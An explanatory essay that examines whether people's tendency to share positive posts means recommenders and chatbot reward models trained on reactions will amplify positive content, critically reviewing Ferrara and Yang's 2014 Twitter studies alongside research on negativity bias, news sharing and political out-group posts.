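# Does the sharing of positive content on social media mean that systems trained on user reactions will amplify it?

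## The claim and the steps it depends on

Social media platforms record whether people like, share, reply to or scroll past each post. Companies such as Meta and TikTok use these records to train the software that decides which posts each user sees next. Developers have also trained chatbots on the thumbs and hearts people give to chatbot answers. In both cases the system learns from human reactions, so a bias in those reactions could carry over into what the system shows or writes.

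The claim is that people share and react to pleasant material more than unpleasant material, so a system trained on their reactions will show or produce more pleasant material. The evidence for the first half comes largely from Twitter posts from September 2014. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Quantifying the Effect of Sentiment on Information Diffusion in Social Media*, found that the positive posts got more retweets and favourites. Retellings soon generalised the finding from Twitter to all social media, as in the title of GOOD's *Positive content does better on social media*.

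The same reasoning can also support the opposite conclusion. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why social media users like sharing negative news*, the researcher David Stillwell cites evidence that readers are more likely to share negative articles, and suggests that algorithms would therefore be more likely to put such articles at the top of news feeds. Both arguments could be right about different material, but they could hardly both be right about the same feed, and the form of the reasoning alone cannot show which one is.

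### Terms

*Valence* is whether a text expresses pleasant (positive) or unpleasant (negative) feeling. "We got the flat!" has positive valence, and "The landlord kept our deposit" has negative valence. Valence doesn't depend on whether the news is true or good for anyone, so a gleeful post about a rival's injury counts as positive. Researchers can also score a batch of posts. *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (Ferrara and Yang, 2015) uses the formula V = 2p/(p + n) − 1, where p and n are the fractions of positive and negative tweets in the batch. Thirty positive tweets and ten negative ones give a valence of 0.5, however many neutral tweets the batch contains.

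*Engagement* means recorded user actions such as likes, shares, replies, clicks and viewing time. Someone who watches a cooking video to the end and sends it to a sister has engaged with it twice. Raw counts depend on how many people saw the item, so *Changes in Sentiments and User Engagement for 2024 U.S. Presidential Candidates* (2024), a study of TikTok videos, divides comments, shares and likes by views. A video with 50 shares from 1,000 views has a share rate of 5%.

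A *recommender* is a system that selects and orders existing items for each user, such as the software that picks which of several hundred new posts an Instagram user sees first. A *reward model* is used to train chatbots. It scores a chatbot's answers, and training adjusts the chatbot to get higher scores. If the reward model gives a warm reply 0.8 and a curt one 0.3, training makes replies like the warm one more likely.

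Both kinds of system usually work from a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers want. For example, a platform's designers may want users to find their time well spent. They can't observe that directly, so they count likes instead.

*Amplification* is the difference between how much of a kind of content a ranked feed shows and how much a stated baseline shows. A common baseline is the chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. If 60% of the posts in the ranked feed are positive and 50% in the chronological feed are, the ranking amplifies positive posts by ten percentage points. If both feeds are 60% positive, the ranking does not amplify positive posts.

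### Posting, remembering, sharing and selecting

People use the phrase "positivity bias" for at least four different things. People may post more positive text than negative. They may remember pleasant things better. When they see a post, they may be more likely to share it if it is positive than if it is negative. And a ranking system may select more positive posts than its baseline contains. Only the last of these is amplification, and none of the other three guarantees it.

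Suppose the users of a small network write 80 cheerful posts and 20 angry ones in a day, and each post gets 1,000 views. Viewers share cheerful posts in 1% of views and angry posts in 2%. The cheerful posts then get 80 × 10 = 800 shares, and the angry posts get 20 × 20 = 400. Cheerful posts outnumber angry ones four to one and get twice as many shares in total, even though a viewer is twice as likely to share an angry post.

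If a recommender fills a 20-post feed with the posts that viewers are most likely to share, it will pick the 20 angry ones. A chronological feed of 20 would hold about 16 cheerful posts and 4 angry ones, so the ranking raises angry posts from 20% of the feed to 100%, even though people on this network mostly write cheerful posts. Real recommenders combine many signals and tailor the result to each user, and few feeds would change this much. But the example depends only on a difference between how often people write a kind of post and how often they share it when they see it.

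Unequal exposure can also make share counts misleading. If the platform shows a cheerful post 5,000 times and an angry post 1,000 times, then at the share rates above, the cheerful post gets 50 shares and the angry one gets 20. An analyst who saw only these counts would wrongly conclude that people prefer to share cheerful posts.

Schöne, Garcia and colleagues (2023) found something like the split between posting and sharing in *Negative expressions are shared more on Twitter for public figures*. They compared 427,502 tweets by verified public figures with 428,213 by ordinary users, all from January 2019. Both groups wrote more positive tweets than negative ones, but negative language was associated with more retweets than positive language, and the gap was wider for the public figures. The study measured retweets per tweet but not views, so it could not show how often people who saw a tweet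 shared it. It does show that a platform's users can write mostly positive posts while negative posts get more retweets each.

Memory is even less closely connected to the data a feed uses. A person can remember a friend's wedding photographs fondly for years without having pressed a button under them, and the recommender uses only button presses, clicks and viewing time.

### Pollyanna and the power of bad

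The idea that people lean towards the pleasant is much older than social media. In 1969 the psychologists Boucher and Osgood proposed the *Pollyanna hypothesis*, named after the heroine of a 1913 novel who looks for something to be glad about in every situation. It holds that people everywhere use positive words more often and more diversely than negative ones, and learn them more readily. Matlin and Stang, in their 1978 book *The Pollyanna Principle*, extended the idea from communication to memory and thought. Matlin and Gawron (1979), in *Individual Differences in Pollyannaism*, state that people process pleasant information more accurately and efficiently than less pleasant information. The term had come to cover many different things by then, and they derived fourteen separate measures of the tendency from 133 students.

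The part about vocabulary has the most data behind it. In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014) took the most common words from 24 collections of text in ten languages, including books, news, tweets, film subtitles and song lyrics. They paid native speakers to rate how each word made them feel, from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest), and gathered about five million ratings. In every collection the median word scored above the neutral 5, and the positive bias was nearly as strong for rare words as for common ones. But the raters saw each word by itself, and a sentence can be unhappy even if it contains several happy words, as in "He was never a friend and none of his gifts brought any joy." Dodds and colleagues therefore warn that their result does not mean every text is positive. The ratings are also only loosely related to what people write, and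 they don't measure what readers share.

Part of the evidence on memory comes from diaries. *Life Is Pleasant—and Memory Helps to Keep It That Way!* (Walker, Skowronski and Thompson, 2003) draws on 23,202 diary entries by 229 people. The diarists rated each event as they recorded it, and on average called 59.5% of events pleasant and 25.8% unpleasant, though 17 of them recorded more unpleasant events than pleasant ones. In related studies, researchers went back to diarists months or years after the events and found that unpleasant feelings had faded more than pleasant ones, but among mildly depressed people both faded at the same rate.

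A review, *In Human Memory, Good Can Be Stronger Than Bad*, traces such effects to people's wish to protect and enhance their view of themselves. If that explanation is right, the effects may not extend to events in other people's lives, which make up most of what social media feeds show. In 1991 Skowronski, Betz and colleagues had students keep one diary about their own lives and another about someone else's. The students reported stronger memories of pleasant events than unpleasant ones in their own lives, but the reverse for the other person's.

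A rival line of research finds that bad events affect people more strongly than good ones. Rozin and Royzman (2001), in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, define *negativity bias* as the principle that in most situations negative events are more salient and potent than positive ones, and outweigh them when the two combine. They observe that brief contact with a cockroach ruins a good meal, but adding a delicacy to a plate of cockroaches doesn't make it edible. Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001), in *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, surveyed research on emotion, learning, relationships and first impressions, and found hardly any exceptions to this pattern. They suggest it evolved because someone who overlooks an opportunity may regret it, but someone who overlooks a danger even once may die.

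Showing that bad things are "stronger" than good ones requires a fair comparison, which is hard to arrange. In *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, Farsides (2020) asked Baumeister how anyone can know that a good thing and a bad thing are equal in size. Baumeister pointed to experiments that fix the amounts. For instance, people who gain or lose the same sum of money react more to the loss. There is no similar way to match a holiday photograph with a report of a burglary.

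The two traditions conflict less than the titles of their papers suggest. Rozin and Royzman credit the psychologist Guido Peeters and colleagues with observing that positive events are more frequent and negative ones more urgent. Baumeister and colleagues accept that good may prevail over bad by outnumbering it. Walker and colleagues go further, arguing that frequency and staying power are themselves forms of strength, and that good is stronger in both. Much of the disagreement is over whether to compare a good event with a bad one of equal size or to add up all the events in a life.

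In a feed, that is the difference between the 800 total shares of cheerful posts and the doubled share rate of each angry post. The psychology gives some reason to expect many pleasant posts, and some reason to expect each unpleasant post to have a stronger effect on whoever sees it. It does not establish which matters more for sharing, because sharing is a public act, done in front of friends or followers, unlike noticing or remembering something.

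### What has to hold

To get from human reactions to a more positive feed, the inference needs four steps:

1. The tendency to react more to positive material is real and general.
2. The reactions that the platform records capture it.
3. The weights that the system gives to those reactions preserve it.
4. Selection and feedback do not reverse it.

Because the first step says "general", it has to hold for photographs and news reports, for friends and strangers, for platforms beyond the one researchers sampled, and for groups as well as individuals. *Negative emotions concentrate while positive emotions diffuse in football fan rivalries* ranks negativity bias among the most robust findings in psychology, but notes that the research deals almost entirely with individuals and that much less is known about how their biases combine in a community. This gap matters just as much for a positive bias.

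The buttons may not capture this tendency, because a reaction can have a different valence from the post it responds to. *Ideological discrepancy between Facebook pages and shared news* (2026) sorts the reactions to 4,584 posts into positive (Like and Love) and negative (Sad and Angry). No post drew only negative reactions, and only 237 (5.2%) drew more negative reactions than positive. It seems more likely that people also press Like under unpleasant news than that nearly all of this news was pleasant, since a Like can mean "I agree" or "thank you for posting this". A recommender trained on Likes would then learn what people approve of, which may include furious posts. Someone may also watch a distressing video three times without pressing any button.

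A recommender typically ranks posts by a weighted sum of the actions it predicts, so the ranking depends on weights that somebody has to set. Suppose a cheerful post draws five likes and one comment per 100 views, and an angry post draws two likes and three comments. If the platform counts only likes, the cheerful post ranks higher, by five to two. If it counts each comment as worth five likes, the same user behavior puts the angry post ahead, by 17 to 10.

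The fourth step, the easiest to miss, depends more on the best-performing posts than on the average, because a feed shows the top of a ranking. Suppose every positive post has a share rate of 3%, while negative posts average 2% but a tenth of them reach 10%. Positive posts do better on average, but the top of a feed ranked by share rate would be entirely negative. Feedback complicates this further, because people who see a lot of one kind of post may tire of it or come to like it, and people who write posts notice what gets a response.

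The argument works only if all four steps hold, so it can be less plausible than it looks even when each step is plausible. If each step had an independent 80% chance of holding, all four would hold about 41% of the time. The conclusion could still be true if a step failed. For example, a platform's managers could decide to fill its feeds with pleasant posts regardless of how users react, but that would be a deliberate choice rather than a by-product of training on reactions.

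### Choosing posts and writing answers

The claim is usually made about recommenders and chatbots together, but its steps apply to them differently. A recommender chooses among items that already exist. If a platform shows only posts from accounts a user follows, and none of those accounts has posted anything cheerful today, no weighting of likes will put a cheerful post in the feed. A chatbot writes new text, so it isn't limited to existing posts. If its reward model gives higher scores to warm answers, training can make every answer warmer, including answers to questions that don't call for warmth.

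The baseline also changes between Twitter and chatbots. A chatbot has no chronological feed, so the natural comparison is the same model before training on reactions, answering the same questions. The meaning of a reaction changes too. A like on Twitter goes to something another person wrote, often for a crowd, while a heart under a chatbot's answer goes to a reply written for the person who presses it, perhaps about their own essay or marriage. People might favour cheerful tweets and still prefer a blunt answer about a suspicious mole, or the reverse, so extending a finding about tweets to chatbots requires evidence from chatbots.

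## What the Twitter studies measured

Ferrara and Yang wrote two papers about Twitter in September 2014. In the diffusion study, they compared how many retweets and favourites positive and negative tweets received. (A retweet shares a tweet with one's own followers, and a favourite was an earlier version of today's like.) In the contagion study, they examined whether people write happier tweets after the tweets in their feed become happier. Later accounts often merge the two studies, although only the diffusion study is about sharing. Neither study tests a ranking algorithm.

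### Scoring the tweets

Both studies use SentiStrength, a program that estimates the emotion in short, informal texts. It looks up the strength of emotional words and adjusts for negation, booster words such as "very", emoticons and odd spellings. Each tweet gets a positive score S⁺ and a negative score S⁻, both from 1 (no emotion) to 5 (very strong emotion). Ferrara and Yang subtract one from the other to get a *polarity score*:

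S = S⁺ − S⁻

Polarity runs from −4 to +4. Tweets at +1 or above count as positive, tweets at −1 or below as negative, and tweets at 0 as neutral. If "Love the new flat, shame about the damp" scores 3 for positive emotion and 2 for negative, its polarity is +1, so it counts as positive. A tweet that scores 4 on both has a polarity of 0, so it counts as neutral, just like a tweet that expresses no emotion.

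In tests on comments from MySpace, an older social network, SentiStrength identified the exact strength of emotion on the five-point scale with an accuracy of 60.6% for positive emotion and 72.8% for negative emotion. Telling positive from negative is easier, which is partly why Ferrara and Yang use the overall polarity.

If the program's mistakes were random, they would make any real difference between the classes look smaller. Some mistakes are not random, though. SentiStrength cannot recognise sarcasm, so it may count "Great, another cancelled train" as positive. In the contagion study, Ferrara and Yang list swearing and exclamations such as "omfg" among the common words in tweets that scored as negative, alongside "hate", "bored" and "lonely". The program may therefore also count a fan's happy tweet, such as "omfg he waved at me", as negative.

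### Retweets, favourites and speed

The diffusion study used the "gardenhose", a stream of roughly 10% of all public tweets. Ferrara and Yang kept the tweets in English and dropped every tweet with a link, photo or video, because software could hardly detect the emotion in a picture or a linked page. That left 19,766,112 tweets by 8,130,481 users. Of these tweets, 35.95% were positive, 42.46% neutral and 21.59% negative.

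Positive tweets received up to 2.5 times as many retweets as negative or neutral ones, and up to five times as many favourites. These are the largest gaps between the averages the study plots for each polarity score, not typical ones. Negative tweets did no better or worse than neutral ones. If strong feeling of any kind made people share, negative tweets should also have beaten neutral ones, so the result points to something specific to positive tweets.

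On average, positive tweets took almost twice as long as negative tweets to get their first retweet. The paper is inconsistent about how neutral tweets compare. According to its results section, negative tweets were not significantly faster than neutral ones, but its discussion describes them as faster than both positive and neutral tweets. The discussion adds no new analysis, so it is safer to rely on the results section. On that reading, the gap reflects unusually slow positive tweets rather than unusually fast negative ones.

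The averages are above 100 retweets at every polarity score because a few very popular tweets pull them up. To check whether these tweets were responsible for the pattern, Ferrara and Yang repeated the analysis with medians, which a few extreme values barely affect, and found the same trends.

### The tweets that nobody retweeted

The medians do not solve a different problem. The averages leave out every tweet that got no retweets at all, and that was 79.01% of the sample. In the same way, the averages for favourites leave out the 87.68% of tweets that got none. So the study compares how far tweets travel once at least one person has passed them on. It does not compare how many retweets someone can expect after posting a positive tweet or a negative one. That number depends on two things:

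average retweets per tweet = share of tweets with at least one retweet × average retweets among those tweets

Suppose 10 out of 100 positive tweets get retweeted, an average of 250 times each, and 25 out of 100 negative tweets get retweeted, an average of 100 times each. The study's method averages only over tweets that were retweeted, so positive tweets would appear to get 2.5 times as many retweets. But both groups got 2,500 retweets in total, or 25 per tweet, and negative tweets were 2.5 times as likely to get any.

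The real data may not look like this. The 79.01% covers all three classes together, so we can't tell from it whether positive and negative tweets differed in how often they got a first retweet. If neutral tweets matched the overall rate of 21%, the advantage in retweets would vanish entirely only if about 13% of positive tweets and 34% of negative ones got at least one retweet. A smaller difference would still reduce the advantage. With rates of 18% and 27%, for instance, the ratio would fall from 2.5 to about 1.7. The advantage in favourites is harder to explain this way, because negative tweets would have to be five times as likely as positive ones to get a first favourite.

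The speed result gives some reason to suspect a difference. Ferrara and Yang think the most likely explanation for it is that negative tweets provoke stronger reactions, which make some readers more likely to share them. If so, negative tweets should get their first retweet sooner, and fewer of them should get none. The timing data cannot confirm that fewer get none, because they also leave out tweets without retweets and cover only the 1,619,195 tweets whose first retweet turned up in the sample.

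The missing 79% matter a lot because a recommender has to choose among new posts before anyone knows which will catch on. An average over only the successful posts is a poor guide to how a new post will do.

### Who wrote the tweets

The study also does not adjust for how many followers each author had. If people with large followings write more cheerfully than others, positive tweets would collect more retweets even if readers had no preference for them.

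That may not be how Twitter worked in 2014. Schöne and colleagues found that public figures wrote mostly positive tweets in 2019, but so did ordinary users. Still, a study that compares tweets by different people to different audiences cannot separate the effect of a tweet's emotion from the effect of who posted it. In the abstract of their preprint, Ferrara and Yang wrote about how emotions "affect" the spread of tweets. They changed this to "correlate with" in the published version, though the title still refers to quantifying an effect.

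### Popular conversations

In the second half of the diffusion study, Ferrara and Yang examined whole conversations, which they identified by hashtag. They took the 1,522 hashtags that had more than 200 tweets in their sample and did not appear in the month before or after. They then sorted these hashtags by how much of the activity came before and after the busiest day.

The mix of emotions varied with the kind of event. In the 64 conversations that built up to something people expected, such as a football game between Tennessee and Oklahoma, 9% to 12% of tweets were negative, about half the average for the whole sample. In the 156 conversations about unexpected events, the share of negative tweets stayed around that average. Most of the conversations (1,246) were short bursts, in which about 40% of tweets were positive and 15% were negative.

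These figures describe what people wrote in popular conversations, and they lean positive. But the rule for choosing hashtags excludes any subject that people discussed under the same hashtag for several months, such as a war or a long protest. One would expect the most anger in those conversations.

The remaining 56 conversations had similar amounts of activity before and after the peak, and their share of positive tweets rose over time from about 35% to 45%. Ferrara and Yang's example is #PrayForRise, which fans used after a car accident injured a Korean pop singer. She died four days later, and fans kept using the hashtag for several days to commemorate her. Messages of love for a singer who has just died are likely to score as positive, even though her death is bad news.

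### What people saw before they tweeted

Emotional contagion means that people pick up feelings from each other. An earlier Facebook experiment had looked for it by altering people's feeds. Ferrara and Yang looked for it on Twitter without altering anyone's feed. They took a random sample of 3,800 users who had tweeted in English in the last week of September 2014. For each tweet, they collected the posts made in the previous hour by accounts the user followed. They kept only tweets with at least 20 such posts, and again left out anything with a link or media.

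The researchers then needed to know what a feed looked like regardless of what its owner wrote next, so they pooled the earlier posts from all the users and drew random feeds from the pool, each as large as a real one. This *reshuffled baseline* breaks any connection between what a person saw and what that person then wrote.

| Posts in the hour before | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
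| Reshuffled baseline | 34.44% | 48.27% | 17.29% |
| Before a positive tweet | 38.94% | 45.05% | 16.00% |
| Before a neutral tweet | 34.56% | 48.95% | 16.49% |
| Before a negative tweet | 33.35% | 45.02% | 21.63% |

Before people wrote a positive tweet, their feeds contained 4.50 percentage points more positive posts than the baseline, and before they wrote a negative tweet, 4.34 points more negative posts. In a feed of 20 posts, either difference is slightly less than one post.

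The two differences are nearly equal in percentage points, but negative posts were rarer at baseline, so their relative increase was larger. Positive posts were 13% more common than usual before a positive tweet, and negative posts were 25% more common before a negative one.

Another part of the analysis suggests the same thing. Ferrara and Yang grouped tweets by the valence of the feed that came before them, which the paper scores from −1 to +1. Tweets written after feeds at −1 averaged about −0.8, and those written after feeds at +1 averaged about +0.6. The relationship across the groups was close to linear (R² = 0.975), but averaging within groups hides most of the variation between individuals, so the fit is weak evidence of how well anyone could predict a single tweet.

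None of these figures suggests that positive emotion is more contagious than negative emotion.

### The ratios of 1.6 and 3.96

The claim that positive content is more contagious comes from a further step. Ferrara and Yang compared the user's feed in the hour before each tweet with the typical feeds before positive, neutral and negative tweets, shown in the table above. If the closest match was the typical feed for the tweet's own class, they counted the tweet as affected by contagion. They then compared the most susceptible 15% of users, who had the largest share of affected tweets, with the least susceptible 15%. Positive contagion was 3.96 times as common as negative contagion in the most susceptible group and 1.6 times as common in the least susceptible.

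Some of the matches counted in these ratios happen by chance. People who see and write more positive posts than negative ones will have more positive matches even if their feeds don't influence them. In the baseline, positive posts were about twice as common as negative ones (34.44% against 17.29%, a ratio of 1.99). The ratio of 1.6 is smaller than this baseline ratio, and the ratio of 3.96 is about twice as large.

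This check is rough because the matching rule depends on how feeds differ from one another as well as on their average content. A more direct check is to imagine users who ignore their feeds. Suppose their feeds come closest to the positive pattern before 40 out of 100 tweets and to the negative pattern before another 40. If these users write positive and negative tweets at the rates in the diffusion study, 35.95% and 21.59%, they will produce about 14.4 positive matches and 8.6 negative ones. The ratio is about 1.7 even without contagion, so the 1.6 ratio is not evidence that positive emotion spreads more easily.

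There are at least two reasons to distrust the 3.96 figure. One is that the matching is very sensitive. The typical feeds before positive, neutral and negative tweets differ by no more than six percentage points in any class, and one post makes up five percentage points of a 20-post feed, so one extra negative post could move a feed from one category to another.

Ferrara and Yang also classed users as highly susceptible because they had many matches. Someone who nearly always writes cheerful tweets and follows cheerful accounts will have many matches without being susceptible. If such people are more common than their gloomy equivalents, as the overall figures suggest, the highly susceptible group will contain a lot of them. According to the abstract, the highly susceptible users were less likely than the others to adopt negative emotions but no more likely to adopt positive ones, which fits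 poorly with the usual retelling.

A fairer test would measure how often people who had seen an unusually positive feed then wrote a positive tweet, and how often people who had seen an unusually negative feed then wrote a negative one. It would then measure how much each rate exceeded the same people's usual rate. Positive emotion might turn out to be more contagious on that test, but the published ratios do not show that it is.

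### Similar people and shared events

Ferrara and Yang acknowledge that they cannot separate contagion from *homophily*, the tendency of similar people to link to each other. Homophily alone could produce their main result. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, whose members follow only people in their own group and do not influence each other. In one group 47% of tweets are positive, and in the other 22% are, so the baseline across both is 34.5%. Most positive tweets come from the first group, whose members see feeds that are 47% positive, so the average feed before a positive tweet is about 39% positive. That is 4.5 points above the baseline, the same difference that Ferrara and Yang found.

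Real networks are less divided than this, and Ferrara and Yang think it reasonable to assume that contagion and homophily both play a part. A baseline that reshuffled only each user's own feed over the week would have removed much of the problem, but not the effect of shared events. When a team wins, a supporter and the accounts she follows all post happy tweets within the same hour, and hers might have been just as happy if she hadn't seen theirs.

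The paper lists other difficulties. People may express sympathy without feeling it, SentiStrength misses irony, and the analysis assumes that users read everything in their feeds in the hour before they tweeted.

The publicity left out most of these reservations. USC's press release, *Positive Emotions Are More Contagious Than Negative Ones on Twitter* (2015), describes about 20% of users as highly susceptible and four times more likely to "be affected by positive tweets than negative ones", but the paper gives that ratio for the top 15%. The release also quotes Ferrara telling readers that when they post, "you're influencing others", the causal claim that the paper could not establish.

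### From Twitter to Instagram and the news

The press release limited its claims to Twitter, but later summaries also cite the two papers as evidence about Instagram and for the idea that people prefer to share "positive news". Neither paper contains data from Instagram. Both studies removed every post with a photo, video or link, which excluded the kinds of posts that make up Instagram and the way people usually share news articles. Some of the remaining tweets must have been about the news, since people can discuss an election without linking to anything, but the studies did not analyse them separately.

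Headlines such as GOOD's, which replaced "Twitter" with "social media", were probably enough to extend the findings to Instagram, an obvious example of social media. The ambiguity of "good news" makes it easier to extend them to news as well. The phrase can mean a friend's engagement or a newspaper report of a fall in crime, so readers can mistake a claim about sharing one for a claim about sharing the other.

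Waters (2015), in *Share the love with positive posts*, shows how easily both things happen, though the essay does not cite Ferrara and Yang. Waters draws on research about New York Times articles, Facebook posts and the spread of moods between friends, concludes that people want to hear good news, and encourages readers to write more positive posts on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram. The essay mentions Instagram only in this advice and does not identify it as a source of data.

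The difference matters for news. According to Stanford HAI's *The Data Behind Your Doom Scroll*, news sources post almost twice as much negative content as positive, while individual users tend to post more positive content than negative. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports the pattern in its title, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the retellings of Ferrara and Yang.

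### How Twitter ordered its feed in September 2014

Whether the results carry over to a ranked feed also depends on the kind of feed they came from, and Twitter's was still mostly chronological. In the first week of that month, rumours that this might change caused an outcry. AFP's *Uproar over talk of tampering with Twitter stream* (2014) reports that Twitter had long shown tweets in the order people posted them, and quotes its finance chief, Anthony Noto, promising that users would not "wake up one day and find their timeline completely ranked by an algorithm".

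However, the feed was not purely chronological. In August, Steadman (2014) reported in *Twitter's taking away your control over what tweets you choose to see* that the company had begun adding tweets from accounts that users did not follow. The Independent's *Twitter faces backlash for showing tweets from accounts users don't follow* quotes the company as saying it chose these tweets using signals that included their popularity and how people in the user's network were interacting with them. That October, Twitter confirmed in its post *The spirit of experimentation and the evolution of your home timeline* that such experiments now informed the feed.

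The larger change came in February 2016, when Twitter introduced an option that put the tweets a user was "most likely to care about" at the top of the feed. In *Never miss important Tweets from people you follow*, the company said it would turn this on for users in the coming weeks. Ameet Ranadive, a Twitter executive, told AdExchanger that the company had previously built the feed with "recency as the only factor". That is a fair description of how Twitter ordered posts from the accounts a user followed, but it leaves out the other tweets added to the feed since 2014.

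A mostly chronological feed makes it easier to measure what people like to share, because when an algorithm selects what users see, retweet counts partly reflect that selection. This problem was small in September 2014, but Twitter was already showing some popular tweets to more people, which would have brought them more retweets and widened any lead they had. Retweets themselves had the same effect, because each one showed the tweet to the retweeter's followers.

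The studies are limited as a guide to what a ranked feed will show because they record how people behaved when the newest posts came first and mostly came from accounts they followed. In a ranked feed, a post's audience depends on the software's predictions of how people will react, and more of that audience may be strangers to its author. The type of post promoted also depends on which reaction the software rewards. In the 2014 data, software that looked for posts with many favourites would have promoted more of the positive tweets, while software that rewarded a quick first retweet would have promoted more of the negative ones.

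## Where the tendency holds and where it reverses

Ferrara and Yang found that positive tweets got more retweets, but they excluded tweets with links and sampled anyone who tweeted in English. Other researchers have studied news articles, headlines and politicians' posts, and many found that negative material does better. The results vary with the kind of content, who posted it, and which action the researchers counted. They also seem to vary by platform, but few researchers have compared the same content on more than one.

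### Sharing the news

The best-known evidence that people prefer to pass on good news comes from email. As Hansen, Arvidsson and colleagues recount in *Good Friends, Bad News Affect and Virality in Twitter* (2011), Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman collected 6,956 New York Times articles from the autumn of 2008 and checked which ones made the paper's "most emailed" list. Positive articles were more likely to make the list than negative ones, even after Berger and Milkman adjusted for how surprising, interesting and useful each article was and how prominently the paper had featured it. But articles that expressed anger or anxiety were also more likely to make it.

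Berger and Milkman thought the preference for positive material was general, partly because people like to share things that reflect well on them. Hansen and colleagues doubted this because people usually email articles to someone they know, whereas strangers often retweet each other. They thought Twitter might work more like a newspaper, where bad news gets more attention. They predicted that negative feeling would help news tweets spread, and that positive feeling would do the same for other tweets.

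They tested this on 207,782 tweets about the UN climate summit in Copenhagen in December 2009 and a random sample of 348,862 tweets from September 2010. They trained a program to recognise news, scored each tweet's emotion with a list of 1,446 words, and looked at which tweets were most likely to be retweets. They advised anyone who wants to be retweeted to "Sweet talk your friends or serve bad news to the public".

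The results don't fully support the advice. Among English tweets in the random sample, negative feeling was linked more strongly to retweeting for news than for other tweets. But this analysis compared negative tweets with all others, including about 55,000 that contained no emotional words. When Hansen and colleagues left those out, in effect comparing negative tweets with positive ones, the negative tweets were much less likely to be retweets, and whether they carried news made no statistically significant difference. Negative tweets were more likely than positive ones to be retweets only in the climate sample, so the evidence for "bad news to the public" came from one political event.

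Some later studies have found that negative news is shared more. Bellovary and colleagues (2021) examined about 140,000 tweets by 44 news organisations and found that the negative ones got more retweets. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (Watson, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024) covers 95,282 articles that the Daily Mail, the Guardian, the New York Times and the New York Post published between 2019 and 2021. The researchers counted the Facebook and Twitter posts that linked to each article and, after adjusting for other features of the articles, found that users posted links to negative articles 1.91 times as often.

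The effect was larger on Facebook (98% more posts) than on Twitter (34% more), although the researchers had to collect the two datasets differently. The Twitter figure rose to 61% when they counted retweets as well as original tweets. Negative articles were shared more in global news, local news, politics, and family and home. Results for sport were mixed.

Berger and Milkman's study and Watson's both included the New York Times. In 2008 its positive articles were more likely to make the most-emailed list, but between 2019 and 2021 users posted more links to its negative articles on both Facebook and Twitter. The studies are a decade apart and measured emotion differently, so the change from email to social media may not fully explain the difference. But the contrast makes it hard to argue that a newspaper's readers have a fixed preference for good or bad news.

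### A conflicting result from Facebook

The largest body of evidence against a general preference for bad news comes from Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*. They analysed 6,081,134 Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Poland, France and Spain, from January 2020 to April 2024, and trained a program to recognise the negative ones. Negative posts got about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts, with no clear difference in shares.

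The conflict with Watson's study may arise because the two teams counted different things. Watson and colleagues counted people who linked to an article in their own posts, many of whom may have found the article on the newspaper's website. Talaga and colleagues counted responses to the news organisation's own Facebook post. A reader could ignore the Guardian's post about a flood and still send the article to a local group. Nationality doesn't explain the conflict, because the drop in engagement was especially clear in the United States and the United Kingdom, where all four of Watson's newspapers are based.

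The choice of outlets also affects the results. Talaga and colleagues found that negative posts did better at some outlets and worse at others, and they argue that this is why studies of a few outlets can find strong effects that disappear in a broader sample. Watson's team studied only four newspapers. The earlier studies that Watson and colleagues summarise are just as mixed. For example, positive feeling predicted the sharing of Dutch news articles better than negative feeling did, while negative articles about European Union politics got more reactions and shares on Facebook.

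Talaga and colleagues' result is also limited evidence that positive content gets more reactions. They compared negative posts with a group that included both neutral and positive ones, so positive posts may have done no better than neutral ones. They had no record of how many people saw each post, so the negative posts may have got fewer reactions because fewer people saw them.

### Public figures and ordinary users

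The author of a post can matter as much as the subject. In Twitter data that Schöne and colleagues collected in January 2019, negative tweets made up 20.67% of public figures' tweets but received 30.92% of their retweets, so the average negative tweet got about one and a half times as many retweets as the average tweet by a public figure. For ordinary users, negative tweets made up 21.95% of tweets and received 24.28% of retweets. Schöne and colleagues did not find that ordinary users' negative tweets got more retweets than their positive ones, so most of that small gain was probably at the expense of neutral tweets.

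The number of followers explained most of the difference between the two groups. Someone with a million followers has met few of them, and Schöne and colleagues suggest that people more readily retweet negative material from someone they hardly know. A man might retweet a senator's bitter tweet about a budget but not a friend's bitter tweet about her divorce. The researchers used follower counts as a stand-in for how well people know each other, so this part of the explanation is untested. Political content explained less of the difference, although negativity increased retweets most for politicians, followed by news outlets.

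If this pattern also held in 2014, it would help explain why Ferrara and Yang's result differs from those of the news studies. The 8.1 million users Ferrara and Yang studied must have been mostly ordinary people, while Bellovary's team studied only news organisations.

Health posts show that subject alone doesn't determine whether positive or negative posts get more reactions. *Using Artificial Intelligence Methods to Evaluate the Effect of the National Cytomegalovirus* covers 14,136 posts about cytomegalovirus, a common infection that can harm babies before birth. Of the positive posts, 31.6% got at least one like, comment or retweet, compared with 29.8% of the neutral posts and 18.7% of the negative ones. These figures include posts that got no reaction, which Ferrara and Yang's averages leave out, so they are better evidence of how a new post is likely to do.

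But *Strategic Use of Negative Emojis in Messaging-Based Interventions for Public Health Communication* reports the opposite pattern. In 257,648 tweets from 46 health accounts, tweets with negative emojis averaged 39.5 likes, compared with 20.6 for tweets without emojis and 16.4 for tweets with positive emojis. Negative emojis were still associated with more engagement after the researchers adjusted for differences between accounts. However, only 1,312 tweets had negative emojis, and a message can include one without being unpleasant, such as a vaccine reminder with a worried face.

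### Posts about political opponents

In politics, the posts that are shared most may be the ones about the other side. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) examined 2,730,215 Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted several kinds of words in each post and estimated how shares and retweets changed with each extra word of a given kind, after adjusting for the account's follower count and whether the post had a link, photo or video.

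| Each extra word | Change in shares and retweets |
|---|---|
| Refers to political opponents | +67% |
| Expresses negative emotion | +14% |
| Expresses both emotion and moral judgement | +10% |
| Refers to the author's own side | No clear change |
| Expresses positive emotion | −5% |

These are averages over eight sets of posts, and the smaller effects varied among them. Negative words were associated with slightly fewer shares for conservative news outlets on Facebook, and positive words with slightly more retweets for conservative members of Congress.

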